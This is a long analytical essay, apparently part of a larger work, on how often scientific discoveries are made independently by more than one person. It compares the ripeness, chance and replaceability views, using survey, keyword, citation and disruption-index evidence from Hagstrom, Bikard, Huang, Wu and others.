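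Adding ten thousand ideas with *m* = 0.001 to the mixture that reproduces Merton's list would not change the list of multiples, because about ten of them would be discovered once and practically none twice. But the share of possible discoveries that nobody makes would rise from 44 percent to about 94 percent. The lists also omit discoveries made only once, and including them can change the estimate of *m* drastically. Clancy reports that Hill and Stein found independent duplicates for only 2.9 percent of proteins in an archive that covers nearly the whole field. In a single Poisson distribution, that share implies an *m* of about 0.06 rather than 1.

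Simonton's better argument is based on the spread of the counts. If ripe conditions gave every capable person a high chance of success, the number of discoverers would vary less than in a Poisson distribution, where the mean and variance are equal. For example, if ten people each have a 50 percent chance, the number who succeed has a mean of 5 but a variance of only 2.5. Simonton found the mean and variance nearly equal in the historical data, which suggests that each person's chance was usually small. But differences between ideas add to the variance and could hide larger chances. Merton's view also doesn't require any individual to be likely to succeed, because a thousand people with a 1 percent chance each are almost certain to produce a discovery between them.

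In a 2004 book, Simonton tried to settle the dispute by combining the theories, with chance as the primary cause. He argued that logic, genius and the spirit of the age mattered mainly by helping or constraining the chance combination of ideas. Merton could have described the same process with accumulated knowledge as the primary cause. To decide between the two accounts on evidence, researchers would need a list of problems made in advance, so that they could also count the ones nobody solved.

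### What the view predicts for the four kinds

If duplication is chance, kinds of contribution differ in how often they are duplicated only because they differ in *n*, the number of people or groups trying, or *p*, the chance that each succeeds. Merton's argument implied that the differences should disappear once equal numbers of capable people are at work, but on the chance view they can remain, because *p* can still differ. Suppose a hundred laboratories each have a 3 percent chance of making a measurement. The expected number of successes, *m*, is then 3, and 84 percent of such measurements that anyone makes will be made by more than one laboratory. If a thousand people each have a one in ten thousand chance of forming a new concept, *m* is 0.1, and only 5 percent of the concepts that anyone forms will be duplicated. But a theorem and a measurement with the same *n* and *p* should have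 the same duplication rate.

The chance view can become as hard to refute as the ripeness view. We can estimate only the product *np* from the counts, so a defender can explain any duplication rate afterwards by choosing a suitable *p*. A test has to measure *n* or *p* separately. If twice as many groups take up a problem and each group's chance stays the same, *m* should double. Where duplicates are rare, the share of multiples should also roughly double, from about 5 percent at *m* = 0.1 to about 10 percent at *m* = 0.2.

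Researchers can run that test when they can count the groups pursuing a known target, such as a protein or a famous conjecture. For a new concept or problem definition, it is unclear whom to count, because nobody can list the people working on a question before it has been posed.

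## The view that some kinds of contribution are harder to replace

A third view is that the likelihood of duplication depends on the kind of contribution, even in a field full of capable people. Several laboratories can pursue the same protein at once, but someone who asks a new question may be the only person working on it. On this view, findings about known targets should be duplicated fairly often, while new concepts and problem definitions should rarely be.

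### Three conditions for a duplicate

Two people are likely to duplicate each other's work if they see the same problem, they have the same means of solving it, including knowledge, skill, instruments and data, and the problem has one answer that everyone would recognise. Merton had already listed a shared problem and accumulated knowledge and tools as conditions. The third condition is an addition to his, and it matters because two people with the same training can take up the same question and still produce work that nobody would call the same.

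Schindler's *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery* explains that Thomas Kuhn separated discoveries that scientists expect from those that surprise them. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists at the CERN laboratory found it almost fifty years later. They knew what they were looking for and could tell when they had found it. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 because he happened to notice a screen glowing when he ran his cathode-ray tube. Other experimenters had been producing X-rays with similar equipment without realising it, so they had not seen that there was a problem to investigate.

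After observing something unexpected, scientists still have to work out what it is, and Kuhn thought there was no definite point at which they have done so. Oxygen was his main example. Carl Scheele, Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier all have some claim to have discovered it in the 1770s. Priestley produced the gas but took it for ordinary air with less phlogiston, a substance that chemists wrongly believed in. Lavoisier, working from a hint of Priestley's, saw that it was a distinct gas but wrongly thought it contained the principle of acidity. Kuhn concluded that the question of who discovered oxygen first has no answer.

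The discovery of oxygen is hard to reconcile with this view, because nobody expected it and yet three people have a claim to it. Whether all three made the same discovery depends on how well someone must understand a thing to have discovered it. So when a problem has no recognisable answer, duplicates may only seem rare because they are hard to count.

Researchers can also duplicate a discovery without working on the same problem. Carl Anderson found the positron in 1932 with little guidance from theory. At about the same time, Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini found it with the help of Paul Dirac's equation, which had predicted it, though they held back their results until the following year. People with different aims can find the same particle, but it is harder to see how they could arrive at the same concept unless something in their subject leads them both to it.

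### What the conditions predict for each kind

| Kind of contribution | Do others see the problem? | Do they have the means? | Is there one recognisable answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-driven finding | Yes for a known target, no for an accident | Yes, if the instruments are common | Usually |
| Theorem | Yes for a published conjecture | Sometimes only a few specialists | Yes |
| Technique | Often, because many people feel the need | Often | No, several devices may do |
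| Concept or problem definition | Seldom | Often | Seldom |

Findings about known targets should therefore have the most duplicates. Theorems come next, with fewer duplicates mainly because few people master the methods. Techniques come third if a duplicate must be the same device, but they could overtake theorems if any device that meets the same need counts. Concepts and problem definitions come last, although they often require the least equipment, because other people haven't thought of the question, and even those who have may not agree on what would answer it.

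The conditions also help explain why the chance model needs different numbers for different kinds. Suppose a field has *N* researchers. Let *a* be the share who take up a problem in some period, *b* the chance that each of them solves it, and *c* the chance that a solution takes one particular form. The mean number of people who produce that form is

*m* = *N* × *a* × *b* × *c*.

An example with invented numbers shows how two conditions that partly fail can combine to make duplicates very rare. If 5 percent of a field of 1,000 people work on a well-known conjecture, each has a 4 percent chance of proving it, and only one answer is possible, *m* is 2. By the Poisson formula, about 69 percent of such theorems that anyone proves will have more than one discoverer. If only 0.5 percent of the field is in a position to look for a new concept, each of those people also has a 4 percent chance of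 finding it, and the concept could take four equally likely forms, *m* is 0.05 and the share falls to about 2.5 percent.

### Stent's comparison with art

The molecular geneticist Gunther Stent argued in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972) that scientific creations are no less unique than works of art. He was answering the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who had reviewed James Watson's memoir of the double helix. Chargaff wrote that without Shakespeare there would be no *Timon of Athens*, but that in science "What A does today, B or C or D could surely do tomorrow." Stent asked scientific friends and colleagues, and to his surprise most agreed with Chargaff.

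Stent thought that they were comparing the wrong things. Nobody else would have written the exact words of either *Timon* or Watson and Crick's paper. But Shakespeare had read the story of Timon in a collection published forty years earlier, and another dramatist might also have shown how injury can turn a generous man to hatred. The play's content is therefore less unique than Chargaff supposed, and if we also count how Shakespeare presented that content, we should do the same for the paper. Thirteen years later, in *Meaning in Art and Science*, Stent put the objection more sharply by saying that Chargaff had compared a work of art with the content of a work of science.

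Stent granted that others would have found the structure of DNA, but he thought they would have done so piecemeal, over many months or years. One researcher might have seen that the molecule has two strands and another that hydrogen bonds join them, while others might have worked out which chemical bases pair up and how the molecule copies itself. Several more would meanwhile have published wrong structures. He also thought that multiple discoveries are "rarely, if ever, identical", and that historians count them as the same because their ideas overlap.

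He did find one real difference between science and art, which is how well a work survives paraphrase. One sentence about a double-stranded, self-complementary helix conveys the essence of Watson and Crick's discovery, whereas a one-sentence summary of *Timon* is a platitude. The same test helps separate kinds of scientific contribution. A theorem loses almost nothing when restated, but a new concept may lose more, as the dispute over the central message of Keynes's *General Theory* suggests.

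Crick (1974), in *The double helix*, was not completely convinced. He was fairly sure that he would not have solved the structure of DNA without Watson, but he doubted that the discovery could have waited more than two or three years. Rosalind Franklin was two steps from the answer, although she was about to leave DNA to work on a virus. Maurice Wilkins was about to work on the problem full time and try building models. Linus Pauling was a less certain rival than Crick had once assumed, since Pauling later said that he took a while to give up his own structure even after seeing the right one.

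Crick also denied that a piecemeal discovery would have had much less impact. Researchers worked out the genetic code gradually, but it still made a great impression. He thought that the structure of DNA had made Watson and Crick, rather than the reverse. In *The effect of individual personalities in science*, a 1993 interview, Crick accepted that a scientist's personality can help put ideas across in the short term.

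This is an informed guess from someone with every reason to exaggerate his own importance, so it deserves some weight. But DNA is an unfavourable case for Stent, because several groups wanted the structure of the molecule and it has only one. The Spectator's (1973) report on his article named Einstein and Darwin as the scientists whose work people wrongly think others would have done. Their main contributions were concepts, and Stent's argument is more likely to hold for those.

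### Would a different framework have done the same job?

Even if nobody else would have produced a certain concept, science might have lost little without it, because another concept might have served the same purpose. Li and colleagues make this argument about Turing's machine and Church's lambda calculus.

Kinzel's *State of the field* surveys a philosophical debate about a larger version of this question. Ian Hacking asked whether any successful investigation of the same subject would at least implicitly contain the same results. The physicist Steven Weinberg believes that physics will reach one final theory wherever it starts. Andrew Pickering, a sociologist of science, imagines a high-energy physics without quarks that is as successful as the actual one. If Pickering is right, physicists working independently might never arrive at the concept of a quark, but other concepts could do the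 same job.

The historian Peter Bowler argues that if Darwin had not written *On the Origin of Species*, biologists would have gone without a theory of natural selection, and theories in which evolution heads towards a fixed goal would have dominated the late nineteenth century. He does not claim that this biology would have been as successful as ours. Wallace also proposed natural selection, so Bowler's argument presumably depends on what Darwin's book did for the idea, and a second discoverer may not be able to do the same.

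In the invented example of the concept with four possible forms, there is a 95 percent chance that nobody else produces the original form and an 82 percent chance that nobody else produces any of the four. The second figure is still high mainly because so few people were in a position to look. Someone who thinks the concept was replaceable must also argue that people who never asked this question would have asked another one that served as well.

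It is difficult to show whether science could have gone differently. Critics of the idea demand to see the successful alternative. Historians have offered theories that lost before anyone fully developed them, such as phlogiston chemistry, but a critic can reply that those theories lost because they were worse. Kinzel thinks no amount of historical evidence from one side will persuade the other.

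### Importance seen beforehand and afterwards

Clancy reaches a related conclusion by sorting ideas by how promising they look. If researchers can see that an idea will be important, more of them pursue it, so someone else will probably find it if its first discoverer does not. He therefore expects the main trunk of knowledge to be robust, but the positions of its branches and twigs to depend on who happened to do the work. The ideas at risk are those that are "important in retrospect but not in prospect". Few people pursue them, so if one scientist gives up, it may be a long time before anyone else succeeds.

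Clancy's division does not match the four kinds exactly. A famous conjecture looks important before anyone proves it, while a minor lemma may turn out to matter decades later. An accidental finding such as X-rays also has no visible importance beforehand. New problem definitions will usually fall on the vulnerable side, since people can hardly judge the promise of a question they have not thought of. But the division could easily become circular. If the only evidence that an idea looked unpromising is that nobody else pursued it, then its apparent lack of promise cannot explain why nobody else did. Hill and Stein avoid this for proteins by predicting importance from information available before the work began, but it is much less clear how anyone could do that for a concept.

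The distinction matters to researchers who want to achieve something that would not have happened without them. They can learn from multiples which discoveries would probably have been made anyway, but they can learn more from discoveries that nobody else was close to making. General relativity is often suggested as an example.

Singletons are hard to verify. Stent observed that nobody discovered the structure of DNA after 1953 because Watson and Crick already had. The record can therefore look the same whether a discovery had rivals two years behind or none. Work that scientists ignored or rejected is more informative. Between 1914 and 1916, Michael Polanyi published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. Leading scientists thought it ridiculous because it seemed to conflict with what they had just learned about electrical forces. According to Stent, nobody rediscovered it until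 the 1950s. An ordinary discovery would probably be repeated sooner, because the beliefs that led people to reject Polanyi's theory would also have discouraged them from looking for it.

Rarity is also a poor guide to value, and a researcher who looks only for ideas that nobody else would have may find many that are of little value to others. Suppose one researcher finds a result worth 100 units a year two years before someone else would have, while another finds a result worth 2 units a year forty years before someone else would have. The first adds 200 units and the second adds 80, even though the first result is easier to replace.

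### What would count against the view

A single duplicated concept, such as natural selection, would not refute the view that concepts are rarely duplicated. A list of concepts with one author each cannot establish it either. The fairest comparison may be within mathematics, where every theorem has an exact statement. Someone could compare the duplication rates of theorems that settle published conjectures and theorems that nobody had conjectured, choosing ones that need similar methods and come from areas of similar size. If the rates were the same, a shared problem would matter much less than this view implies.

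As another test, Clancy suggests taking the hundred most cited Soviet mathematics papers that never reached readers outside the Soviet Union and counting how many had a counterpart elsewhere. One could then separate the papers that proved theorems from those that introduced new concepts or questions. If mathematicians elsewhere had arrived at the new concepts as often as they had proved the theorems, the predicted order would be wrong.

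Anyone testing this view has to classify contributions before looking for duplicates. Natural selection, for example, can be classified as a new concept or as a new answer to the old question of how species change. If defenders of the view choose the second classification only after learning that Wallace discovered natural selection independently, no duplicated concept could ever count against them.

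## How often researchers are anticipated, by field

All three views make predictions about how often ordinary research is duplicated, which can't be measured from lists of famous cases. Several researchers have tried to measure it by asking scientists whether it had happened to them, tracking new words, or looking for papers that later authors cite in similar ways. Their results vary widely, and a single survey produced figures of 1.2 percent and 63 percent. Most of the spread comes from differences in what they counted, so it's hard to tell how much the fields themselves differ.

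### Asking scientists

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom ran the classic survey in 1966 and published it as *Competition in Science* (1974). He sent a questionnaire to a random sample of mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists at American universities that offered graduate degrees, and telephoned people who didn't reply. Hong and Walsh (2008), in *For Money or Glory?*, report that 1,947 people answered, a response rate of 89 percent. Because so few people didn't respond, the results can't have been skewed much by scooped scientists being more likely to answer.

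Sixty-three percent of the scientists Hagstrom surveyed said that another scientist had anticipated them at least once, and 16 percent said it had happened more than once. Hagstrom also asked how concerned they were about being anticipated in their current research, and 1.2 percent chose the answer that they already had been.

Clancy doubles this last figure, 1.2 percent, to estimate a risk of roughly 2.5 percent per project. People who answer a questionnaire at a random moment are on average halfway through a project, so they have faced only about half of its risk.

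That estimate depends on the answers of about 23 people, and sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 1.5 to 3.5 percent. It may be too low, because the survey probably missed scientists who gave up a project when they saw a rival's paper and so would no longer describe it as current. But it may be too high for a typical project, because long projects are more likely to be under way when a questionnaire arrives and give rivals more time to publish first.

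If every project carried an independent 2.5 percent risk of being anticipated, a scientist would need about 39 projects to reach the career figure of 63 percent anticipated at least once. That seems like a lot for people who were mostly partway through their careers. If they had completed 20 projects, the risk per project would have to be nearly 5 percent. Perhaps scientists counted looser matches when they looked back over a career, or the question about current research missed many abandoned projects.

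Repeat cases are also rarer than expected. If all scientists faced the same constant risk and 63 percent had been anticipated at least once, about 26 percent should have been anticipated more than once, but Hagstrom found only 16 percent. Differences in risk between scientists make the gap harder to explain, because the most exposed should have been anticipated several times. Scientists may learn to avoid being anticipated, since Hagstrom found that competition leads them to change specialties and keep their research secret. They may also have forgotten some cases or never heard about them.

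### Comparing disciplines

Hagstrom found that disciplines differed in how often their members were anticipated, and he could explain some of the difference. He also found that scientists who publish a lot are more likely to be anticipated. Fields differ in how much their members publish, so career figures would be hard to compare even if everyone had a perfect memory. At a risk of 2.5 percent per project, someone who completes 15 projects has a 32 percent chance of being anticipated at least once, while someone who completes 60 has a 78 percent chance. A field with short projects would therefore look much more duplicated than a field with long ones, even if the risk per project were the same.

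The question about current research avoids this problem, but only 23 people said that someone had already anticipated them. Hagstrom divided his sample into six groups, separating experimental physicists from theoretical ones and experimental biologists from other biologists. That is an average of about four anticipated people per group, too few to show whether theorists are anticipated more often than experimenters.

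The evidence on how much scientists worry is better. Hong and Walsh compared responses to Hagstrom's survey with those from a 1998 survey by Walsh and other colleagues, which asked the same question about current research. Both surveys also asked whether scientists felt safe discussing their work with others doing similar research.

| Field | At least slightly concerned, 1966 | At least slightly concerned, 1998 | Not safe with everyone, 1966 | Not safe with everyone, 1998 |
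|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental biology | 63% | 81% | 55% | 87% |
| Mathematics | 60% | 68% | 45% | 55% |
| Physics | 68% | 67% | 48% | 64% |

The columns on concern include the few people who had already been anticipated. In 1966 levels of concern were similar across the three fields. By 1998 experimental biologists were clearly more worried than in 1966, and Hong and Walsh found that they accounted for most of the overall rise. The apparent rise in mathematics may be noise, since only 38 mathematicians answered the question in 1998. The 1998 sample came from the membership lists of professional societies, and only about half of the people contacted replied.

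Scientists' concern about being anticipated is a poor measure of how often it happens. In 1966 nearly two thirds of scientists were at least slightly concerned, but only 1.2 percent reported that someone had already anticipated their current work. Hagstrom found that young scientists and those who had been anticipated before worried more, so concern in a field can be high partly because its members are young. Scientists may also worry more in fields where coming second hurts them more, even if it happens no more often.

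Secrecy may cause duplication, because groups that hide their work can't divide up a problem or avoid each other's projects. In the 1998 data, concern about being anticipated was the strongest predictor of secrecy, and its effect was larger among biologists than among mathematicians and physicists. Hong and Walsh point out that a survey taken at one time can't show which causes which.

A later survey by Jerry Thursby and colleagues asked researchers whether they disclose results before publication. Chemistry World's *Study reveals that preprints are a force to be reckoned with* reports that computer scientists and engineers were the least likely to do so and social scientists the most likely. The most common reason for not disclosing was fear of being scooped. Computer scientists may disclose less because they have more rivals, but customs and commercial interests also vary between fields.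 The survey didn't measure how often researchers were scooped.

### Counting new words

Other researchers have looked for duplicates in the papers themselves, which avoids relying on scientists' memories. Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, studied a field that applies evolutionary biology to health and disease. They collected 6,456 papers by people who were listed in the field's international directory or had worked on one of two textbooks. A computer then identified each paper's keywords, which were words much more common in the paper than in general American English. They counted a keyword as an innovation if it had not been a keyword in any earlier paper in the collection, from 1991 onwards, and later papers continued to use it.

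Clancy reports that 3,488 new words appeared between 2007 and 2011 and then again in at least one later year. In 197 cases (5.6 percent), more than one paper introduced the word in the same year.

Clancy thinks this probably overstates independent discovery, because one author can publish several papers with the same new word. In 2010, six papers introduced "epigenome", the set of controls that turn genes up or down. Four of the six came from overlapping groups of authors, so Painter and colleagues counted the six papers as three independent events. They checked only five words this way, choosing ones that appeared in every later year.

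A bigger problem is that papers can share a new word without sharing an idea. In 2009, five papers were the first in this collection to use "triglyceride", a type of fat, though other scientists already used the word. One paper dealt with the heritability of fatty liver disease, another with lung development in newborn rats, and another with diet and metabolic disorders among adults in Samoa. It would be strange to say that any of them had scooped the others.

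Chance alone can produce many such coincidences. If an established scientific word is used in an average of one paper a year, the Poisson formula implies that more than one paper will use it in 42 percent of the years in which it appears at all. So a word can easily enter the collection twice in one year without anyone having had a new idea.

Painter and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 papers introducing the five words they studied were independent, because they shared no authors and did not cite one another. This measures how often simultaneous papers were independent, not how many innovations had duplicates. The five triglyceride papers also had no references in common, which makes it more likely that they were written independently but less likely that they addressed the same problem.

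Word searches can also miss real duplicates. The New York Times' *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered* (2006) describes an extreme example. In 1996 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a randomized rule for choosing among forecasts, then learned that others had made the same discovery at least 16 times since the 1950s. The statistician David Blackwell had presented it as a theorem about controlled random walks, and later papers had titles such as "Universal Portfolios". Vohra said none of the discoverers had realised their work wasn't original. Researchers in that position would have told Hagstrom that nobody had anticipated them, so surveys miss these cases too.

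The same article also shows the opposite risk, which is counting deliberate repetition as independent discovery. Researchers ran 64 clinical trials on whether the drug aprotinin reduced the need for blood transfusions during surgery, and every trial found that it did. One doctor had looked at the earlier studies and suspected that others running trials had looked at them too. If he was right, many of the later trials were replications, and a count of similar papers would wrongly include them as multiples.

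### Finding pairs through citations

In *Idea twins*, Bikard (2020) used citations to compile his list of 10,927 pairs of papers. Researchers who habitually cite two papers together inside the same brackets probably regard them as making the same point. Clancy notes that journals often printed the two papers back to back, which is one way editors acknowledge a joint discovery.

The papers come from PubMed, a database of biomedical research with 29.3 million entries. The number of pairs is about 0.04 percent of the number of entries, but this isn't a duplication rate because many of those papers could never have made the list. Each paper in a pair needs at least five citations, and the full text of at least three papers citing both must be available. Clancy could not tell how many papers meet these conditions. If a tenth do, there is one pair for every 270 eligible papers, and if a hundredth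 do, one for every 27. The list also leaves out rarely cited duplicates and projects that scientists dropped after someone else published first.

Bikard needed reliable pairs of papers, not a rate of duplication, so it doesn't matter how many duplicates the list misses. Bikard compares the pairs to human twins, who have nearly the same genes, so differences between them can reveal the effects of their surroundings. If two papers contain the same idea and only one becomes influential, researchers can look for the reason in where each came from.

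*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) compares two fields directly. Huang examined 36,113 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR between 2017 and 2025, including rejected ones, using the embedding disruptiveness measure, which places papers close together when similar later work builds on them. Huang found 483,809 pairs of papers from the same year that had nearly the same position and no authors in common. Only 162 pairs remained after Huang required each paper to have a clear topic and at least three citations from other ICLR papers. The two papers were on the same topic in only four of those pairs.

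Huang concludes that simultaneous discovery is about ten times rarer in AI than in physics. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn had already applied the same measure to physics in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), identifying 18,417 papers as possible duplicates. But of the 80 they checked by hand, only 34 were independent duplicates.

The difference between the fields could easily come from the way Huang searched. The citation data cover only ICLR papers, so a technique that one group sent to ICLR and another sent to a rival conference would not appear as a pair. A third of the papers had no clear topic and were therefore ineligible. Huang also confirmed a pair only if neither paper cited the other, which excludes independent duplicates when one cites the other as concurrent work. The physics study, by contrast, identified independent duplicates by their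 authors' explicit references to their counterparts.

Huang's explanation is that machine-learning researchers post their papers online quickly, so when two groups make the same discovery independently, the second sees the first group's paper in time to cite it. The second paper then appears to build on the first. If Huang is right, independent discovery may be just as common in machine learning as in physics, but harder to detect.

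*More of the same?* (2026) covers more fields but measures something further from duplication. For each year it compares 300 papers in each of eight fields, from astrophysics to psychology, with 3,000 papers from the previous five years. The share of text that closely matched an earlier passage in meaning averaged 0.43 percent in 2015–2020 and 1.34 percent in 2025. It was higher in 2025 in every field, though by very different amounts. Human reviewers of 176 matched pairs of papers estimated that the later paper cited the earlier one 6.7 percent of the time. The uncited matches may include rediscoveries, unacknowledged borrowing and standard phrasing, but the comparison can't distinguish between them.

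### Why the figures can't be ranked

| Measure | Result | Unit counted | How the match was judged | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom, whole career | 63% | Scientist | Scientist's own opinion | Rises with the number of projects |
| Hagstrom, current research | 1.2%, or about 2.5% per project | Scientist's current project | Scientist's own opinion | Misses abandoned projects |
| Hill and Stein | 2.9% | Protein | Closely related protein in an archive | Covers one specialised field |
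| Painter and colleagues | 5.6% | New word | Same word in the same year | Joins papers on unrelated questions |
| Bikard | No rate | Pair of papers | Later authors cite them together | Unknown number of eligible papers |
| Huang | 4 same-topic pairs among 36,113 papers | Pair of papers | Similar successors and the same topic | Misses duplicates outside ICLR |

The table's figure for evolutionary medicine is twice the one for structural biology, but the two aren't comparable, because two papers that use the word "triglyceride" have much less in common than two structures of closely related proteins. If Hill and Stein had counted every pair of papers that mentioned the same type of molecule, their figure would have been far higher. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first imply a rate of only about 0.02 percent, but that rate leaves out duplications that never became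 formal disputes.

The 2.5 percent risk per project estimated from Hagstrom's survey is easier to compare with the 2.9 percent of proteins that were duplicated. If exactly two teams worked on each duplicated protein, about 2.8 percent of all teams were beaten. The two estimates are close, which makes a risk of a few percent plausible for ordinary projects in these fields. This isn't strong confirmation, because the projects were decades apart and the survey estimate has a wide margin of error.

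### Fields and kinds of contribution

These problems leave few reliable differences between fields. Hagstrom found that disciplines varied in how often their members were anticipated, though some of that variation may come from how many projects people complete. Between 1966 and 1998, experimental biologists became more worried about rivals, while physicists did not. This evidence doesn't show whether mathematicians duplicate one another's results more or less often than biologists when both are judged by the same standard.

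Even a reliable ranking of fields would reveal little about which kinds of contribution are duplicated most often, because every field contains several kinds. Physicists make measurements, build instruments, prove theorems and propose concepts, and Hong and Walsh combined experimental and theoretical physicists in their comparison. ICLR papers include new techniques, mathematical results and experimental findings. Contributions in structural biology are unusually uniform, so the field is a poor guide to the rest of biology.

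One field can have a higher duplication rate than another just because it produces a different mix of contributions. Suppose that in every field researchers duplicate 4 percent of data-driven findings and 0.5 percent of new concepts. The overall rate will be 3.65 percent in a field where nine tenths of contributions are findings and the rest are concepts, and 2.25 percent in a field split evenly between them. The first field will look more competitive, even though each kind of contribution has the same rate in both. The mix can also hide a real difference, if a field with few findings has more people working on each problem and so ends up with the same overall rate as a field with many findings.

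Competition also varies within a discipline, which is one reason Hagstrom analysed 35 separate specialties. If a crowded specialty that mostly produces measurements had more duplicates than a small one in the same discipline that mostly produces theory, the cause could be the number of people or the kind of work. To separate these causes, someone would have to classify individual contributions and compare different kinds within specialties of similar size.

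## Whether disruptive small-team papers come in pairs

Nobody can sort millions of papers by hand into findings, techniques, theorems and concepts. A rough substitute, computed from citation databases, is the *disruption index*, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing the works it built on. Small teams score higher on it than large ones, which may be because they have ideas nobody else would have had. If so, disruptive papers should rarely have duplicates.

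### How the index works

Take one paper and look at everything published after it. Let *F* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and *R* the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith, who introduced the index for patents in 2017, defined it as

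*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*).

Suppose a paper describes a new method for dating rocks and cites three older papers. Over the next ten years, 50 papers cite only the new one, 20 cite it along with an older one, and 30 cite only the older ones. Then *D* = (50 − 20)/100 = 0.3. If half of the 50 had also cited an older paper out of courtesy, *D* would be (25 − 45)/100 = −0.2. If instead one of the older papers were famous, and 1,000 papers rather than 30 cited only the older work, *D* would be about 0.03. Most real papers score close to zero because many later papers cite only the older work.

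The highest possible score is 1, for a paper that completely replaces its sources in later citations, and the lowest is −1. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) compares two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. One introduced a model of how systems such as sandpiles organise themselves into a critical state. It scores 0.86, because most later authors cite it without its sources. The other reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted in the 1920s. It scores −0.58, because authors who cite it almost always cite Bose and Einstein too.

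### The fall with team size

Wu and colleagues analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. As teams grew from one member to 50, the average disruption score fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Of single-author papers, 8.6 percent were in the most disruptive 5 percent, compared with 1.4 percent of ten-author papers. The pattern held in about 90 percent of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, where researchers publish mainly in conference proceedings, which the database left out.

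When Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author, those with fewer co-authors still tended to score higher for disruption, so the fall in scores as teams grow isn't only due to different people working in small teams.

They also found that small teams draw on older and less popular work, while large teams build on recent successes. Scientific American's *If You Want Creative Solutions, Keep Your Team Small* summarized this as large teams solving problems and small teams generating new ones to solve. This suggests that large teams may be more replaceable, since other teams are probably trying to solve the same acknowledged problems, whereas someone reading forgotten papers may have no rivals.

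But Wu and colleagues measured how later authors cited each paper, not how replaceable it was. They did not look for other people who had reached the same result, or estimate how much later it would have been found without the paper.

Simple arithmetic also suggests that small teams' discoveries should be duplicated more often. A hundred researchers working alone can make a hundred independent attempts at a problem, but in teams of ten they can make only ten attempts. If every attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the mean number of discoverers is 1 for the soloists and 0.1 for the teams. By the Poisson formula, about 42 percent of the soloists' discoveries would have more than one discoverer, against 5 percent of the teams'. Large teams presumably succeed more often per attempt, but their success rate would have to be ten times as high to close the gap.

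Disruptive papers are also not especially likely to contain new concepts, the kind of contribution that seems hardest to replace. Wu and colleagues found that "theory" and "model" are more typical of the titles of papers with negative scores. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, agree with earlier research that methods are more disruptive than theories. This makes sense because people who use a method usually cite the paper that introduced it and don't need to cite earlier work.

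Scientists' own opinions of their work don't match the index either. *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?* (Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey in which researchers in Norway said which of their papers were groundbreaking. Across 1,214 papers by 459 authors, the papers they called groundbreaking scored slightly lower on average than their other papers. It also cites an analysis of 335 papers behind *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, which found that 77 percent answered a known question in a way that fitted existing theory. One would most expect rivals for breakthroughs of this kind, and there is no particular reason for them to score highly on the index.

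### Papers that displace the same reference

Li and colleagues used the same index to argue nearly the opposite, that breakthroughs come in multiples. They reason that a high score means a paper has displaced its most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles, so two papers that displaced the same reference must have done the same job. They selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and counted those with the same most-cited reference as multiple discoveries.

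To support this, they checked whether disruptive papers belong to the same field as the work they displace. Among the most disruptive 2 percent of papers, 62 percent shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.5 percent expected for two papers chosen at random. Random pairs are the wrong comparison because researchers mostly cite work in their own field, so ordinary papers would also share a field with their top reference far more often than random pairs do. The fields are also very broad. Li and colleagues divided about 41 million articles among 292 fields, with an average of two fields per article, or roughly 280,000 articles in each field. Two papers can both belong to molecular biology without having discovered the same thing.

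Some of their examples show how loose the match can be. The 1995 paper that reported a planet orbiting a sun-like star displaced a survey of how often such stars have companion stars. The 1985 paper on the hole in the ozone layer displaced a 1978 paper on the slow movement of air through the stratosphere. Another paper could displace the star survey without having anything to do with planets, or displace the air movement paper without mentioning ozone, and still count as a duplicate under the rule. The rule also doesn't require the two papers to be close in time, or the later authors to be unaware of the earlier paper.

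Li and colleagues report 624 multiples, which they say they identified with a language model, Llama 3.1, but they don't explain in their methods what the model compared. If they used it to check from the papers' text whether the contributions were the same, the evidence is better than the rule about references suggests. If all the multiples come from the 12,564 papers, they include at least 1,248 of them, or about a tenth. Even so, most of these breakthroughs had no counterpart, even by a generous standard, unless the average multiple included more than ten papers.

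The study does support a weaker claim. Disruptive papers often appear in areas where someone has already published influential work, so other researchers were probably interested in the same subject. That is some reason to expect rivals, though those researchers may have been asking different questions.

Li and colleagues also found that theories have a shorter "waiting time" than methods, meaning a shorter gap between a paper and the older work it displaced. Turing's paper came one year after Church's, while Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz's 1998 model of small-world networks came 31 years after Stanley Milgram's article on the small-world problem. This gap doesn't measure how long a second discoverer would have taken, so the result isn't evidence that theories are more replaceable than methods. Despite the 31-year gap, another group might have been only a month behind Watts and Strogatz.

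The division into theories and methods is also uncertain. Li and colleagues used a language model to classify each paper from its abstract and its top reference's abstract. The model gave a 63 percent probability that Watts and Strogatz's paper was a theory, although Li and colleagues use it as their standard example of a method.

### What one citation does to a twin

The index has a more serious problem with real duplicates. Suppose two groups report the same discovery in the same month. Later, 80 papers cite both reports, 10 cite only the first and 10 cite only the second, and none of them cites anything older. If neither report cites the other, both score 1. But if the second group hears about the first report just before publication and adds a reference to it, the 80 papers that cite both count as citing the second report along with one of its references, and the 10 that cite only the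 first count towards *R*. The second report's score drops to (10 − 80)/100 = −0.7, while the first still scores 1. If each cites the other, both score −0.7.

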